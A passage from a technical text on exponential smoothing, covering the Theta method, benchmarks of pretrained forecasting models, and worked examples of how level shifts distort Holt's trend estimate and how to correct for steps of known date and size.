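The best-known method of this kind is the Theta method, which Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos published in 2000. It won the M3 competition, a successor to the M-Competition. Its original description looks quite different from exponential smoothing, but Gardner reports that Hyndman and Billah later proved that it is simple exponential smoothing with a drift equal to half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data.

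Halving the slope is a crude form of damping. If a noiseless series grows by 2 per period, the drift is 1, and with α = 0.5 the one-step error settles at (2−1)/0.5 = 2. Each further period adds 1 to the error, so the forecast six periods ahead is 7 too low. The method did well anyway, presumably because growth in many real series does not continue at its past rate. Gardner writes that nobody knows why half the slope is better than any other fraction, or when a fixed drift is preferable to a smoothed trend.

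The M4 competition of 2018, which covered 100,000 series, used the average of simple, Holt and damped exponential smoothing as a benchmark. The winning method combined exponential smoothing with a neural network.

### Comparisons with pretrained models

Exponential smoothing now competes with pretrained models, large neural networks trained on huge collections of series that can forecast a new series without being fitted to it. These models are clearly ahead on broad benchmarks. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) scores models on 100 forecasting tasks by how much they reduce the error of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same season in the last cycle. Amazon's Chronos-2 reduced it by 35.5 per cent and an ensemble of statistical methods by 16.4 per cent, so Chronos-2's error was about 23 per cent lower than the ensemble's. According to *TabPFN-3.5*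 (2026), the top five of 29 methods on the same benchmark in September 2026 were all pretrained models, namely Google's TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0. But many of the tasks have long horizons, such as 168 hours of electricity demand or 30 days of retail sales.

Two 2026 studies test horizons closer to the ones that matter here. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) uses 1,000 monthly series from M4. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) uses values from January 2026 onwards, which the models could not have memorised. Both report the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is a forecast's average absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast on the historical data, so lower is better. AutoETS fits the exponential smoothing family, including Holt's method and the damped trend, and picks one version for each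 series.

| Data | Periods forecast | AutoETS | Theta | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4, monthly | 1–18 | 0.966 | 1.006 | 0.929 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 1–8 | 0.941 | 0.746 | 0.623 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1–13 | 1.817 | 1.499 | 1.073 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 1–14 | 2.468 | 2.448 | 2.418 |
| Electricity, hourly | 1–48 | 1.255 | 1.045 | 1.157 |

On M4, TimesFM-3's error was 4 per cent below AutoETS's. The average of simple, Holt and damped smoothing scored 0.982. A plain average of Theta, AutoETS and automatic ARIMA scored 0.929, the same as TimesFM-3. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no significant difference between their thirteen methods on exchange rates, and Theta ranked first on electricity. They say every model predates their test data, but this is not true of TimesFM-3, which was released in August 2026. Its documented Wikipedia data do end in 2023, however.

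The large gains on Wikipedia may be partly due to training on similar data. Wikipedia page views make up most of the data that TimesFM's developers describe, and a model can learn how such series behave without having seen the test period. Overlap with training data is also a concern for older benchmarks. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, cites an audit of 401 datasets in which only 6 per cent had never been in any model's training data, and complains that many comparisons use poorly tuned statistical methods. The effect of such overlap may be modest, though. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) puts the associated gain below about 5 to 6 per cent of the model's loss for the one model whose training data could be checked.

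Most of these studies don't report the first few periods separately. Ebrahim and colleagues did so for 7,200 simulated series, and the average rankings within each type of series were the same at one, six and twelve periods ahead. *The Simulacrum* (2026) gives results for a new neural network, which estimates exponential smoothing models, on almost all of the 1,001 series in the old M-Competition. The network's mean percentage error is 8.4 at one period, 12.3 at three and 19.1 at six. Gardner and McKenzie's damped trend had errors of 8.3, 12.1 and 17.9 at the same horizons in 1985.

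Holt's own method is still used as a benchmark. In *rfBLT*, Nguyen and Ho (2025) found their new model comparable to traditional methods, including Holt's, on simulated epidemic data, and more accurate on seven-day forecasts of the S&P 500 and of Canadian Covid-19 cases and deaths. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (Cherifa, 2026) compares a small version of Chronos with Holt's method, adding seasonal terms to the latter where the data allow. Across 36 series, Chronos had a MASE of 1.187, against 1.656 for Holt's method. Most of the advantage came from series with weak trends, where Chronos scored 0.982 against 1.671. On strongly trended series it scored 1.393 against 1.641, a difference that was not statistically significant.

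Cherifa then simulated series with known trends to measure how much of the true slope each forecast reproduced over 24 periods. On a linear trend, the Holt-type method reproduced 102 per cent, Chronos 80 per cent and Theta 66 per cent. On a trend that flattened out, the Holt-type method overshot at 134 per cent and Chronos reproduced 49 per cent. Chronos was in effect shrinking the trend, as damping does. Cherifa did not test a damped trend, so it is unclear how much of Chronos's advantage on weakly trended series a single damping parameter would have recovered.

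In one simulation by Ebrahim and colleagues, the series has no underlying growth, but its level jumps by 20, ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70 per cent of the way through the history. With 24 observations, AutoETS had a MASE of 0.766 over the next twelve periods, TimesFM-3 0.807 and Theta 1.327. With 200 observations, all three were between 0.825 and 0.844. Theta's larger error on the short history probably comes from its drift. With 24 observations, the jump gives the fitted line a slope of about 1 per period, and Theta's forecast rises by half that amount each period. With 200 observations, the same jump has little effect on the slope.

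Pretrained models can also extend a recent movement too far. On 101 US macroeconomic series for January 2025 to June 2026, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 0.607 and automatic ARIMA had 0.540, although the difference was not statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average because it forecast that movements such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates would continue much further than they did.

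Statistical methods no longer have much of a speed advantage. In the same study, AutoETS took 107 milliseconds per series on one processor core and TimesFM-3 took 47 on twelve threads, though Holt's method needs only a few arithmetic operations per observation once its constants are chosen. The licence may matter more than speed, since Google released TimesFM-3's weights for non-commercial use only.

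Some pretrained models also accept outside information, such as planned prices and promotions. In *fev-bench*, 42 tasks include time-varying variables of this kind. Giving them to Chronos-2 raised its skill score, here measured on the whole range of forecast outcomes, from 40.9 to 47.0 per cent.

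## How a one-off jump distorts the trend estimate

Holt's method corrects its trend estimate by the same fraction of every error, and the error in the period of a jump is often the largest in the series. Suppose a series without noise grows by g per period, and the estimates of its level and trend are exactly right. In period 1 the series steps up by D, then continues growing by g per period.

The forecast for period 1 misses the whole step, so the first error is D. By the error form of the equations, the level estimate rises by an extra αD and the trend estimate rises by αβD. The level is now too low by (1−α)D, and the trend is too high by αβD. The forecast for period 2 adds the two together, so the mistakes partly cancel, and the next error is

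e₂ = D·(1−α−αβ)

Differencing the series twice gives the errors after that. The values 98, 100, 152, 154, 156 have changes of 2, 52, 2 and 2, and the changes in those changes are 50, −50 and 0. A step therefore becomes +D followed by −D. Gardner and McKenzie give the equation that links these second differences to the forecast errors, and with a step in period 1 it becomes

e₁ = D

e₂ = −D + (2−α−αβ)·e₁

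eₜ = (2−α−αβ)·eₜ₋₁ − (1−α)·eₜ₋₂ from period 3 onwards

The second line matches the formula for e₂ above. From period 3 on, the differenced data no longer contain the step, and every later error results from the first two.

### A step of 50

In the running example the level is 100, the trend is 2, α is 0.5 and β is 0.4. A step of 50 takes the first observation to 152 instead of 102.

| Period | Observation | Forecast | Error | New level | New trend |
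|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 102 | 50 | 127 | 12 |
| 2 | 154 | 139 | 15 | 146.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 156 | 161.5 | −5.5 | 158.75 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 158 | 172.65 | −14.65 | 165.3 | 10.97 |
| 5 | 160 | 176.3 | −16.3 | 168.1 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 162 | 175.9 | −13.9 | 168.9 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 164 | 173.9 | −9.9 | 168.9 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 166 | 171.9 | −5.9 | 168.9 | 1.8 |

The trend estimate jumps from 2 to 12 in the period of the step and peaks at 15 one period later. It rises again because the level estimate is still catching up, which makes the forecast for period 2 too low. By period 3 the level estimate has passed the series and the trend estimate is about seven times the true growth, so the forecasts overshoot the data further. The largest overshoot one period ahead comes in period 5, four periods after the step.

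The error is larger for longer forecasts. The forecast made in period 2 for period 6 is 146.5 + 4×15 = 206.5. The actual value is 162, so the forecast is 44.5 too high, almost as much as the step.

Spreading the step over several periods helps only a little. If the 50 arrives as 10 a period for five periods, the trend estimate peaks at 11.9 in the last of these periods, close to the actual growth of 12 a period. But the extra growth ends there, so the four-step forecast made in that period is 36.8 too high.

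Whether the distortion is visible depends on the noise. With a noise standard deviation of 10, the trend estimate varies by about 2.4 even without a step. A step of 50 raises the trend by up to 13, which stands out clearly, but a step of 10 raises it by up to 2.6, about as much as noise alone does.

The distortion arises because Holt's equations have no separate way to represent a jump. The corrections for known steps add one, as does *Convexification of mixed-integer quadratic optimization via decision diagrams* (2026), which puts an extra term in each of the two equations. These terms can move the level or the trend directly but are zero in all but a few periods.

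### Why the forecasts must overshoot

The overshoot is not a result of badly chosen constants. Each period changes the trend by αβ times the error, so after T periods the trend's departure from true growth is

b_T − g = αβ·(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T)

If the smoothing constants are in the stable range, the errors die out, and the method then stops correcting its level and trend. Its forecasts stay correct on a series that grows by g each period, so the trend must equal g again. The trend's net change is therefore zero, which means the errors sum to zero and the forecasts overshoot by as much in total as they undershoot.

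In the example, the errors in periods 1 and 2 add up to a shortfall of 65. The forecasts for periods 3 to 10 are all too high, by 69.4 in total. The next forecasts are slightly too low, by about 1.1 at most, and the swings after that are tiny.

A similar argument gives the total distortion of the trend. The level rises each period by the old trend plus α times the error. Over the whole episode the errors sum to zero, so the error corrections add nothing to the level in the end. Yet the level must finish D higher than it would have been without the step. The trend has to supply the difference, so

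(b₁ − g) + (b₂ − g) + (b₃ − g) + … = D

The excess trend in the example is 10, 13, 11.9, 8.97, 5.7 and so on, which adds up to 50, the size of the step. This total eventually equals the size of the step for any smoothing constants, as long as β is above zero.

A low β therefore spreads the distortion out without reducing its total. With β = 0.1 and the same α, the trend peaks at 6.0 instead of 15, but in period 10 it is still 4.3, more than twice the true growth. With β = 0.4, it falls back below 2 by period 8. The trend stays at 2 only when β = 0. The level then closes half of the remaining gap each period, so the errors are 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, which add up to 100 with no overshoot.

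The two totals, 100 and 0, have a common explanation in the average age of the data. Any method in this family forecasts with a weighted average of past observations, with weights w₁ for the newest, w₂ for the one before, and so on, which add up to one. The error in the step period is D. One period later the forecast has picked up a share w₁ of the step, so the error is D·(w₂ + w₃ + …), and the period after that it is D·(w₃ + w₄ + …). Add up all the errors and w₁ appears once, w₂ twice and w₃ three times:

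total error after a step = D·(w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃ + …)

The bracket is the average age of the data, which also determines the lag on a growing series. Simple smoothing with α = 0.5 has an average age of 2, so its errors after a step of 50 add up to 100. Holt's method removes the lag, so its average age must be zero, and its errors after a step must also add up to zero.

An average age of zero requires negative weights on old data. In the example, the weights are 0.70, 0.41, 0.18 and 0.03, then −0.05, −0.08 and further negative values. The first three add up to 1.29, so after three observations at the new level the forecast includes 129 per cent of the step.

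The same constraint appears in control engineering. Schmidt's lecture slides, *Control System Design*, cover systems that accumulate their errors twice, as Holt's method does when it adds errors to the trend and the trend to the level. After a step, the errors of such a system sum to zero, so the error must change sign. The answer to one exercise is that no controller can both follow a steadily rising target without lasting error and avoid overshooting after a step.

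The constants do decide what happens after the first overshoot. The errors keep swinging from one side to the other if

αβ > (1 − √(1−α))²

which at α = 0.5 means any β above about 0.17. *Response-Variance Tradeoffs in Adaptive Forecasting* concludes that the values forecasters commonly use lie in the region of oscillation. The pair 0.2 and 0.1, which an earlier author called typical, is also in it, but a full swing there takes about 63 periods and the errors have faded long before.

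Brown's one-constant version is exactly on the boundary. *Dynamics of Exponential Smoothing with Trend and Seasonal Terms* calls it critically damped and its response the fastest possible "without overshoot". After a step, that phrase can only mean without a second swing, because the forecast does overshoot once. If a Brown forecast adjusts the level by half of each error, its errors after the step of 50 are 50, 20.7, 4.3, −4.3, −8.2, −9.5 and −9.3. They then shrink towards zero without turning positive again. The trend estimate peaks at 8.4.

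### Which horizons suffer most

A forecast made in the period of the step, for h periods ahead, starts from a level that is too low by (1−α)D and adds h times a trend that is too high by αβD. It misses by

D·(1 − α − h·αβ)

where a positive value again means that the forecast was too low. The miss changes sign at

h = (1−α)/(αβ)

which is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 periods in the example. Forecasts for one and two periods ahead are too low by 15 and 5, and forecasts for three and four periods ahead are too high by 5 and 15. Around the crossing point the two mistakes nearly cancel, so a forecaster who checks only two- or three-step forecasts made in that period would find little wrong.

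One period later the cancellation is gone. The table gives the actual value minus the forecast, by the period when the forecast was made.

| Forecast made in period | 1 ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead | 6 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the step) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 (the step) | 15 | 5 | −5 | −15 | −35 |
| 2 | −5.5 | −18.5 | −31.5 | −44.5 | −70.5 |
| 3 | −14.7 | −26.6 | −38.5 | −50.4 | −74.2 |
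| 4 | −16.3 | −25.3 | −34.2 | −43.2 | −61.1 |
| 6 | −9.9 | −12.8 | −15.7 | −18.7 | −24.6 |
| 8 | −2.7 | −2.5 | −2.3 | −2.1 | −1.7 |

One-period-ahead forecasts made after the step miss by at most a third of the step's size. Six-period-ahead forecasts made in periods 2 and 3 miss by about one and a half times the step's size, so they are worse than forecasts made before the step, which omit it entirely.

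By period 8 the distortion has almost gone. *Level Shifts, Temporary Changes and forecasting* (1995) finds that untreated level shifts also make ARIMA forecasts considerably less accurate, by an amount that depends on how long before the forecast origin they occurred and on the type of model. A forecaster who produces a plan once a year may never notice the problem, or may produce the plan two months after a price rise, when the trend estimate is still distorted.

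With the trend fixed at 2 (β = 0) and the same α, the four-step forecast made in period 2 is 149.5, which is 12.5 too low, while Holt's method is 44.5 too high. Updating the trend makes the forecast much worse for this series, but gives the better forecast when growth really changes. *Computing System Congestion Management Using Exponential Smoothing Forecasting* (2019) illustrates both cases for simple smoothing, which adjusts to a step without lasting bias but stays behind a sloping line.

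### Step, pulse or change of slope

Holt's method raises the trend after a step because the first observation fits faster growth just as well. If that observation is 152, as before, it could be a step, followed by 154 and 156; a pulse, followed by 104 and 106; or, in an extreme case, a change in growth from 2 to 52 per period, followed by 204 and 256.

| Period | Step: error | Step: trend | Pulse: error | Pulse: trend | New slope: error | New slope: trend |
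|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 12 | 50 | 12 | 50 | 12 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | −35 | 5 | 65 | 25 |
| 3 | −5.5 | 13.9 | −20.5 | 0.9 | 59.5 | 36.9 |
| 4 | −14.7 | 11.0 | −9.2 | −0.9 | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| 5 | −16.3 | 7.7 | −1.6 | −1.3 | 28.6 | 51.6 |
| 6 | −13.9 | 4.9 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 14.7 | 54.5 |

All three have the same first row and the same period 2 forecast of 139, a compromise that fits none of them.

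*The Holt-Winters Approach to Exponential Smoothing* (Goodwin, 2010) describes the common complaint that an unusually high sales figure makes the method overestimate growth, so next month's forecast is too high. This happens after the pulse. After the step, next month's forecast is too low and the forecasts become too high only later, unless α + αβ is above 1. The pulse also makes the trend estimate negative from period 4 to period 6, although the series' underlying growth stays at 2 per period.

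A step, a pulse and a change of slope have different second differences. A step of size D gives +D, −D and then zeros, a pulse gives +D, −2D, +D, and a change of slope gives a single +D. All three start with +D, so the data cannot distinguish them until period 2. Holt's method therefore treats a step as a change of slope, which an equal and opposite change cancels one period later.

Better statistical methods cannot tell whether a jump at the last observation in a series is a pulse or a level shift. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, derive the best estimate of a disturbance's size for each of four types, including these two. At the last observation, all four estimates equal the forecast error, which makes the types "impossible to empirically distinguish".

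If the noise is small, one more observation helps a great deal in telling a one-off jump from a new trend. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) simulate sudden changes in growth in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*. A change of at least four times the noise standard deviation produced a significant error in the first period more than 90 per cent of the time, and a change of twice the standard deviation did so by the second period. But the first error could equally come from an outlier or a step, and they warn that treating it as a new trend could then make the forecasts worse, so they recommend waiting for two errors.

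UK consumer prices in 2021 provide an example. A model with a steady trend forecast too low for April and again for May. The forecaster in this retrospective exercise first made a one-off correction for each month, then replaced both corrections with a new, curved trend. Forecasts from that point to September 2021 had a root mean squared error of 0.15 per cent. Changing the trend was right because price growth really had increased. Holt's method always changes the trend at the first error, by a fraction αβ of that error. This helps when growth has changed, but after a one-off step it distorts the trend estimate.

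### How a jump biases the smoothing constants

A jump from years ago also does harm, because it stays in the data the forecaster uses to choose α and β. Goodwin warns that one unusual value can distort the fitted constants, so forecasts react too slowly or too quickly to genuine changes. In *A study of outliers in the exponential smoothing approach to forecasting*, Koehler, Snyder and colleagues (2012) list level shifts among the outliers that can affect both the estimated constants and the forecasts.

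The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose the series is a straight line plus noise with variance σ², its true growth never changes, and the method starts with the right level and trend. The best constants are then α = 0 and β = 0, because every correction only adds noise. Now put one step of size D into a history of n periods. With β = 0, the noise contributes 2σ²/(2−α) per period to the sum of squared errors. The step contributes D² + D²(1−α)² + D²(1−α)⁴ + …, which adds up to D²/(α(2−α)). The total is roughly

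2nσ²/(2−α) + D²/(α(2−α))

The noise part is smallest at α = 0, whereas the step part is smallest at α = 1. Let k = D²/(nσ²). Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

α² + kα − k = 0

With five years of monthly data, a noise standard deviation of 10 and a step of 50, k is 0.42 and the best α is 0.47. Without the one month in which the step occurs, the best α would be zero. Even a step of 20 would raise it to 0.23. An α of 0.47 raises the typical one-step error in ordinary months by about 14 per cent for as long as the forecaster keeps using it.

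The step has the opposite effect on β. With a positive β, it adds 2D²/(α(4−2α−αβ)) to the sum of squared errors, which is more than with β = 0 at every α because the overshoot creates further errors. The noise part also grows with β. The fit therefore leaves β at zero here, and in a series whose growth does drift, a step tends to pull β below its proper value. The fitted model then has a level that reacts too quickly to noise and a trend that reacts too slowly to real changes.

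This changes if the starting trend is wrong. Many programs take it from a regression line through the history, and a step tilts that line. In the same five-year series, a step of 50 halfway through makes the fitted slope 3.25 instead of 2. A β of zero would keep that error throughout, so the search may now return a positive β only to remove it.

Simulations by Chen and Liu confirm that the direction of the bias in α depends on the kind of disturbance. They generated 500 series of 100 observations from the model that underlies simple smoothing, with a true α of 0.4, and added one disturbance at observation 40. A model that included the disturbance's date and type gave an average estimate of about 0.38. Ignoring a pulse of five standard deviations lowered the estimate to 0.35, because the best forecast does not respond to a pulse. Ignoring a disturbance of the same initial size that faded by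 30 per cent a period raised the estimate to 0.45.

For a lasting step of five standard deviations in such a series, the same trade-off as above gives a best α of about 0.55. Ignoring the disturbance also inflated the estimated standard deviation of the noise from 0.97 to about 1.3, which would make prediction intervals a third too wide.

### What damping can and cannot do

A damped trend limits how far a distorted trend can carry the forecast. In a four-step forecast, Holt's method adds 4b. With φ = 0.8, the damped version adds

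(0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096)·b = 2.36b

With a level of 146.5 and a trend of 15 in period 2, damping lowers the forecast for period 6 from 206.5 to 181.9, which is still 19.9 above the actual value of 162. Damping helps more at longer horizons because the total trend added to the level never exceeds 4b, but one period ahead it removes only a fifth of the distorted trend.

Damping also shrinks the trend in the updating equations, so a program that uses φ = 0.8 throughout does somewhat better. Starting from the same level of 100 and trend of 2, it has a level of 145.1 and a trend of 12.9 after period 2. Its four-step forecast of 175.6 is 13.6 too high. The forecast made a period later is 16.4 too high, compared with 50.4 for Holt's method.

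The errors no longer have to sum to zero, because a damped trend lags behind steady growth and its average age of data is above zero. The total after a step is

D·(1−φ) / (α·(1−φ+φβ))

or 38.5 in the example. The forecasts fall short by 67 in the first two periods and then overshoot by about 30, less than half of what Holt's method has to repay.

Damping also makes the forecast too low when there has been no step. On a series that grows steadily by 2 per period, the four-step forecast with φ = 0.8 settles 5.1 below the actual value. A φ low enough to hide most of a step also removes much of the real growth, because damping shrinks the whole trend estimate, both the 2 from real growth and the 13 from the step.

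## Correcting the forecast for a step of known date and size

A forecaster who knows the date and size of a step can give it its own term, so that it never shows up as an error and there is no need for damping to hide it. The size may come from a tax rate, a contract or a price list, or the forecaster may have to estimate it from data, which is a separate problem.

### Adding the step inside the method

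Suppose an announced change will add D to the series in period t. The forecast for that period becomes

ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + D

When the observation arrives, the error is its distance from this corrected forecast, and the updates are

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + D + α·eₜ

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + αβ·eₜ

The level absorbs all of D at once, while the trend responds only to the remaining forecast error. In every other period, D is zero and the equations are the usual ones. With a level of 100, a trend of 2 and a step of 50, the forecast is 152. If the observation is 152, the error is zero, the level becomes 152, the trend stays at 2, and the next forecast is 154, which is correct. If the observation is 155, the error is 3, the level becomes 153.5 and the trend becomes 2.6. Apart from the extra 50 in the level, this matches the earlier example with an error of 3.

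In the averaging form of Holt's equations, D has to appear in both:

ℓₜ = α·yₜ + (1−α)·(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + D)

bₜ = β·(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁ − D) + (1−β)·bₜ₋₁

The D in the second equation is easy to forget. Without it, the trend equation treats the level's whole rise from 100 to 152 as growth, and the new trend is 0.4×52 + 0.6×2 = 22. That is 2 + βD, compared with 2 + αβD, or 12, with no correction. Correcting only the level distorts the trend more than making no correction because the level moves by the whole step instead of half of it.

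| Period | Actual | Forecast, D in both equations | Forecast, D missing from the trend equation | Forecast, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 152 | 152 | 102 |
| 2 | 154 | 154 | 174 | 139 |
| 3 | 156 | 156 | 182 | 161.5 |
| 4 | 158 | 158 | 181.8 | 172.7 |
| 5 | 160 | 160 | 177.9 | 176.3 |

The faulty version forecasts the step period perfectly, so a forecaster who checks only that period will think the correction works. But its forecast from period 1 for six periods ahead is 152 + 6×22 = 284, while the actual value is 164. The trend must then fall by 20, and because each unit of error changes it by 0.2, later errors must add up to −100.

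The error form can also go wrong. Gardner describes the in-method correction as adding an adjustment factor to the forecast equation and letting the updating equations run normally. If "normally" means that the new level is ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + α·eₜ, without D, the level after the step is 102 and the next forecast is 104. The error of 50 then occurs one period after the step, unless the forecaster keeps adding D to every later forecast. Starting the level update from the corrected forecast avoids this.

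The same correction works for other methods in the exponential smoothing family. With a damped trend, the forecast is ℓₜ₋₁ + φ·bₜ₋₁ + D, and D is not damped, because the step lasts. With multiplicative seasonal factors, D must be in seasonally adjusted units, so a rise of 65 in a month with a factor of 1.3 gives D = 50.

### Three ways to get the same forecasts

If the software cannot change the level in the middle of a run, the forecaster can subtract D from the step observation and every later one, run the standard method on the reduced series, and add D back to the forecasts. Alternatively, the forecaster can add D to every observation before the step, as if the new price had always applied. Both approaches give the same forecasts as changing the level.

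For an upward step of 50, subtracting 50 from the data after the step gives the same errors and trends as adding 50 to the data before it, with levels 50 apart. The two adjusted series differ by a constant. Adding a constant c to every observation and to the starting level raises the first forecast and the first observation by c, so the error does not change. The new level is the forecast plus α times the error, so it also rises by c, and the trend does not change. The same happens in every later period.

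Here are the first two procedures on a noisier series, starting from a level of 100 and a trend of 2. The step occurs in period 1.

| Period | Observation | Forecast, level adjusted | Observation − 50 | Forecast of the reduced series | With 50 added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 152 | 105 | 102 | 152 |
| 2 | 152 | 156.1 | 102 | 106.1 | 156.1 |
| 3 | 158 | 155.8 | 108 | 105.8 | 155.8 |
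| 4 | | 159.1 | | 109.1 | 159.1 |

Adding 50 to the earlier history raises the level in period 0 from 100 to 150, and every forecast from then on is the same as in the third column.

The procedures agree only if the starting values move with the data, as they do when they come from a regression line or the first observation. If level and trend both start at zero, adding 50 to the history makes the first errors larger, and the procedures differ until the effect of the starting values fades. Multiplicative seasonal factors also make the procedures differ, because a seasonal swing of 10 per cent is larger around 150 than around 100. Percentage errors differ too, because the same errors are divided by different actual values.

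The difference matters more when the forecaster refits the smoothing constants. Adjusting the level once corrects the current forecast, but the raw history still contains the jump. If a program refits the constants to that history every month, the step will raise α, as the last section described. The forecaster should therefore store the date and size of each step with the data and have the program apply them on every run.

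### Steps that multiply the series

A price rise of 5 per cent with unchanged volumes multiplies revenue by 1.05, and the growth of revenue along with it. If a series would have gone 102, 104, 106 and a change multiplies it by 1.5, it goes 153, 156, 159. The growth is now 3 a period. This is not quite a step as defined so far, since the growth in units changes even though the percentage growth does not. The correction multiplies both estimates by the ratio r:

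forecast = r·(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

ℓₜ = r·(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁) + α·eₜ

bₜ = r·bₜ₋₁ + αβ·eₜ

In the averaging form, the change in the level becomes ℓₜ − r·ℓₜ₋₁, and r also multiplies the old trend. Dividing the later observations by r, or multiplying the earlier ones by it, gives the same forecasts for the same smoothing constants. Refitted constants may differ slightly, because errors after the step count for more or less than earlier errors in the raw series but are on the same scale in a rescaled one. The forecaster can also work with the logarithm of the series, where the step adds ln r and the correction for an additive step applies.

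Sweden's cut in food tax is a recent test of the ratio. According to MojaNorwegia's *New data surprised economists across Scandinavia*, the government cut value-added tax (VAT) on food from 12 to 6 per cent at the start of April 2026. If shops pass on the whole cut and change nothing else, prices fall to 1.06/1.12 = 0.946 of their old value, a drop of 5.4 per cent. Trading Economics' *Sweden CPI Food* gives Statistics Sweden's food price index as 132.46 in March and 125.14 in April, a drop of 5.5 per cent. A Swedish Government Offices press release, *Livsmedelspriserna sjönk med 5,5 procent efter halveringen av matmomsen* (2026), reports the same figure from an official follow-up.

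Multiplying March's 132.46 by the ratio gives a forecast of 125.36 for April, which is 0.22 too high. Without the correction, and with a starting trend of zero, the forecast is 7.32 too high. At the usual constants the trend then becomes −1.46 a month, so a forecast six months ahead includes a further fall of 8.8 points, more than the tax cut caused. Prices fell again in May, but only by 0.4 per cent, according to Statistics Sweden's *Konsumentprisindex 2020=100 efter varu-/tjänstegrupp, tabellinnehåll och månad*.

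### Steps still in the future, and ramps

Forecasters often know about a step several periods before it happens. If it is due k periods from now, the forecast for h periods ahead is

ℓₜ + h·bₜ when h is less than k

ℓₜ + h·bₜ + D when h is k or more

The level and the trend stay as they are until the step date. With a level of 100, a trend of 2 and a step of 50 due in three periods, the forecasts are 102, 104, 156 and 158. Adding D to the level on the day of the announcement would make the next two forecasts 50 too high. If several steps are due, each forecast includes every step dated on or before the period it covers. For a proportional step, r multiplies the whole of ℓₜ + h·bₜ from period k onwards.

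Xinhua's *Sweden's inflation falls sharply in July* (2026) reports that Sweden's reduced tax rate on food runs through the end of 2027. If the government keeps to that date and shops pass on the increase in full, food prices will rise by 5.7 per cent (1.12/1.06) in January 2028. A three-month forecast made in October 2027 should include this rise.

A forecaster of annual inflation, rather than the price index, has to allow for one more step. The annual rate compares each month with the same month a year earlier. It dropped in April 2026, when only the later month had the lower tax, and it will jump back in April 2027, when both months have it, even if no prices change.

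With a ramp, the forecaster adds each instalment in the period when it arrives. For a ramp of 10 a period over five periods, the one-step forecast for each of those periods is ℓ + b + 10, and the method makes no errors on a noiseless series. A forecast three periods ahead includes three instalments.

Entering the full 50 on the first day gives errors of −40, −2, 17.4, 23.6 and 22.0 over the five periods, compared with 10, 13, 11.9, 9.0 and 5.7 with no correction. In this case, correcting a slow ramp as if it were a sudden step is clearly worse than ignoring it. A common example of a slow ramp is a price rise that reaches customers only as their contracts come up for renewal, where the instalments can be worked out from the renewal dates.

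### Corrections outside the method

In many firms, a planner adjusts the method's forecast after it is produced. Suppose the planner adds 50 to a forecast of 102. The published forecast of 152 is right, but the method's error is still calculated from 102, so the whole step counts as an error and the method's forecast for period 2 is 139. The actual value in period 2 is 154, so the published forecast is too high, at 189, if the planner adds 50 again, and too low, at 139, if the planner stops.

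Neither is right, because the method has already adjusted to part of the step. The correct addition is the error the uncorrected forecast would have, which is 15 for period 2 but −70.5 for a six-period forecast made in that period. To correct the forecasts by hand, a planner would have to calculate this error at every horizon.

Williams and Miller (1999), in *Level-adjusted exponential smoothing for modeling planned discontinuities*, proposed building judgmental adjustments into exponential smoothing and tested the idea on Medicaid expenses in Virginia. They write that adjustments made outside the method can give sound initial forecasts but less accurate updates, along with "misleading signaling effects".

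Many forecasting systems raise an alarm when the method's error is unusually large. If the step is handled outside the method, the error is 50 when the step arrives as planned and zero when it doesn't, so the system raises the alarm in the wrong case. If the step is handled inside the method, the error is zero when the step arrives as planned and −50 when it doesn't.

Restricted forecasts are a more formal way to use outside information, which can come from an expert, another forecasting method or a scenario. Rosas and Guerrero (1994), in *Restricted forecasts using exponential smoothing techniques*, express this information as linear restrictions on future values, for example that the next three months must add up to a given total. Their formulas give the best forecasts that meet the restrictions, and Gardner notes that the resulting weights can be converted into smoothing parameters.

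Whether this handles a step depends on how the forecaster states the restriction. The general rule moves each forecast by the gap between the restriction and the original forecast for the restricted period, multiplied by the average change in that forecast's error per unit of error in the restricted period. Restricting only period 1 to 152 gives a gap of 50. In the model behind Holt's method, with the usual constants, a shock of 1 in period 1 moves the next three periods by 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. The restricted forecasts are therefore 152, 139, 151 and 163. From period 2 on, these match the forecasts the uncorrected method produces once the step is in the data, because the rule treats the 50 as an ordinary shock.

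A restriction on the total has the same problem. If the forecaster correctly restricts periods 1 to 3 to add up to 462, the forecasts are 138.6, 153.6 and 169.8. They rise by about 15 a period, while the true growth is 2. To match the true growth, the restrictions have to fix every period 50 above its original forecast, which is the same as adding D. Restricted forecasts seem better suited to cases where only a total is known, such as an annual budget with no monthly breakdown.

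Guerrero and Peña, in *Linear Combination of Restrictions and Forecasts in Time Series Analysis*, add a test of whether the restrictions are compatible with forecasts based on the history. A restriction for a known step will usually fail such a test. If one-step errors have a standard deviation of 10, a restriction to 152 lies five standard deviations from the forecast of 102. Failing the test isn't a reason to drop the restriction, since the history could not have contained the announcement. The test is more useful for catching a typing error or a figure in the wrong units.

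### When the size is wrong

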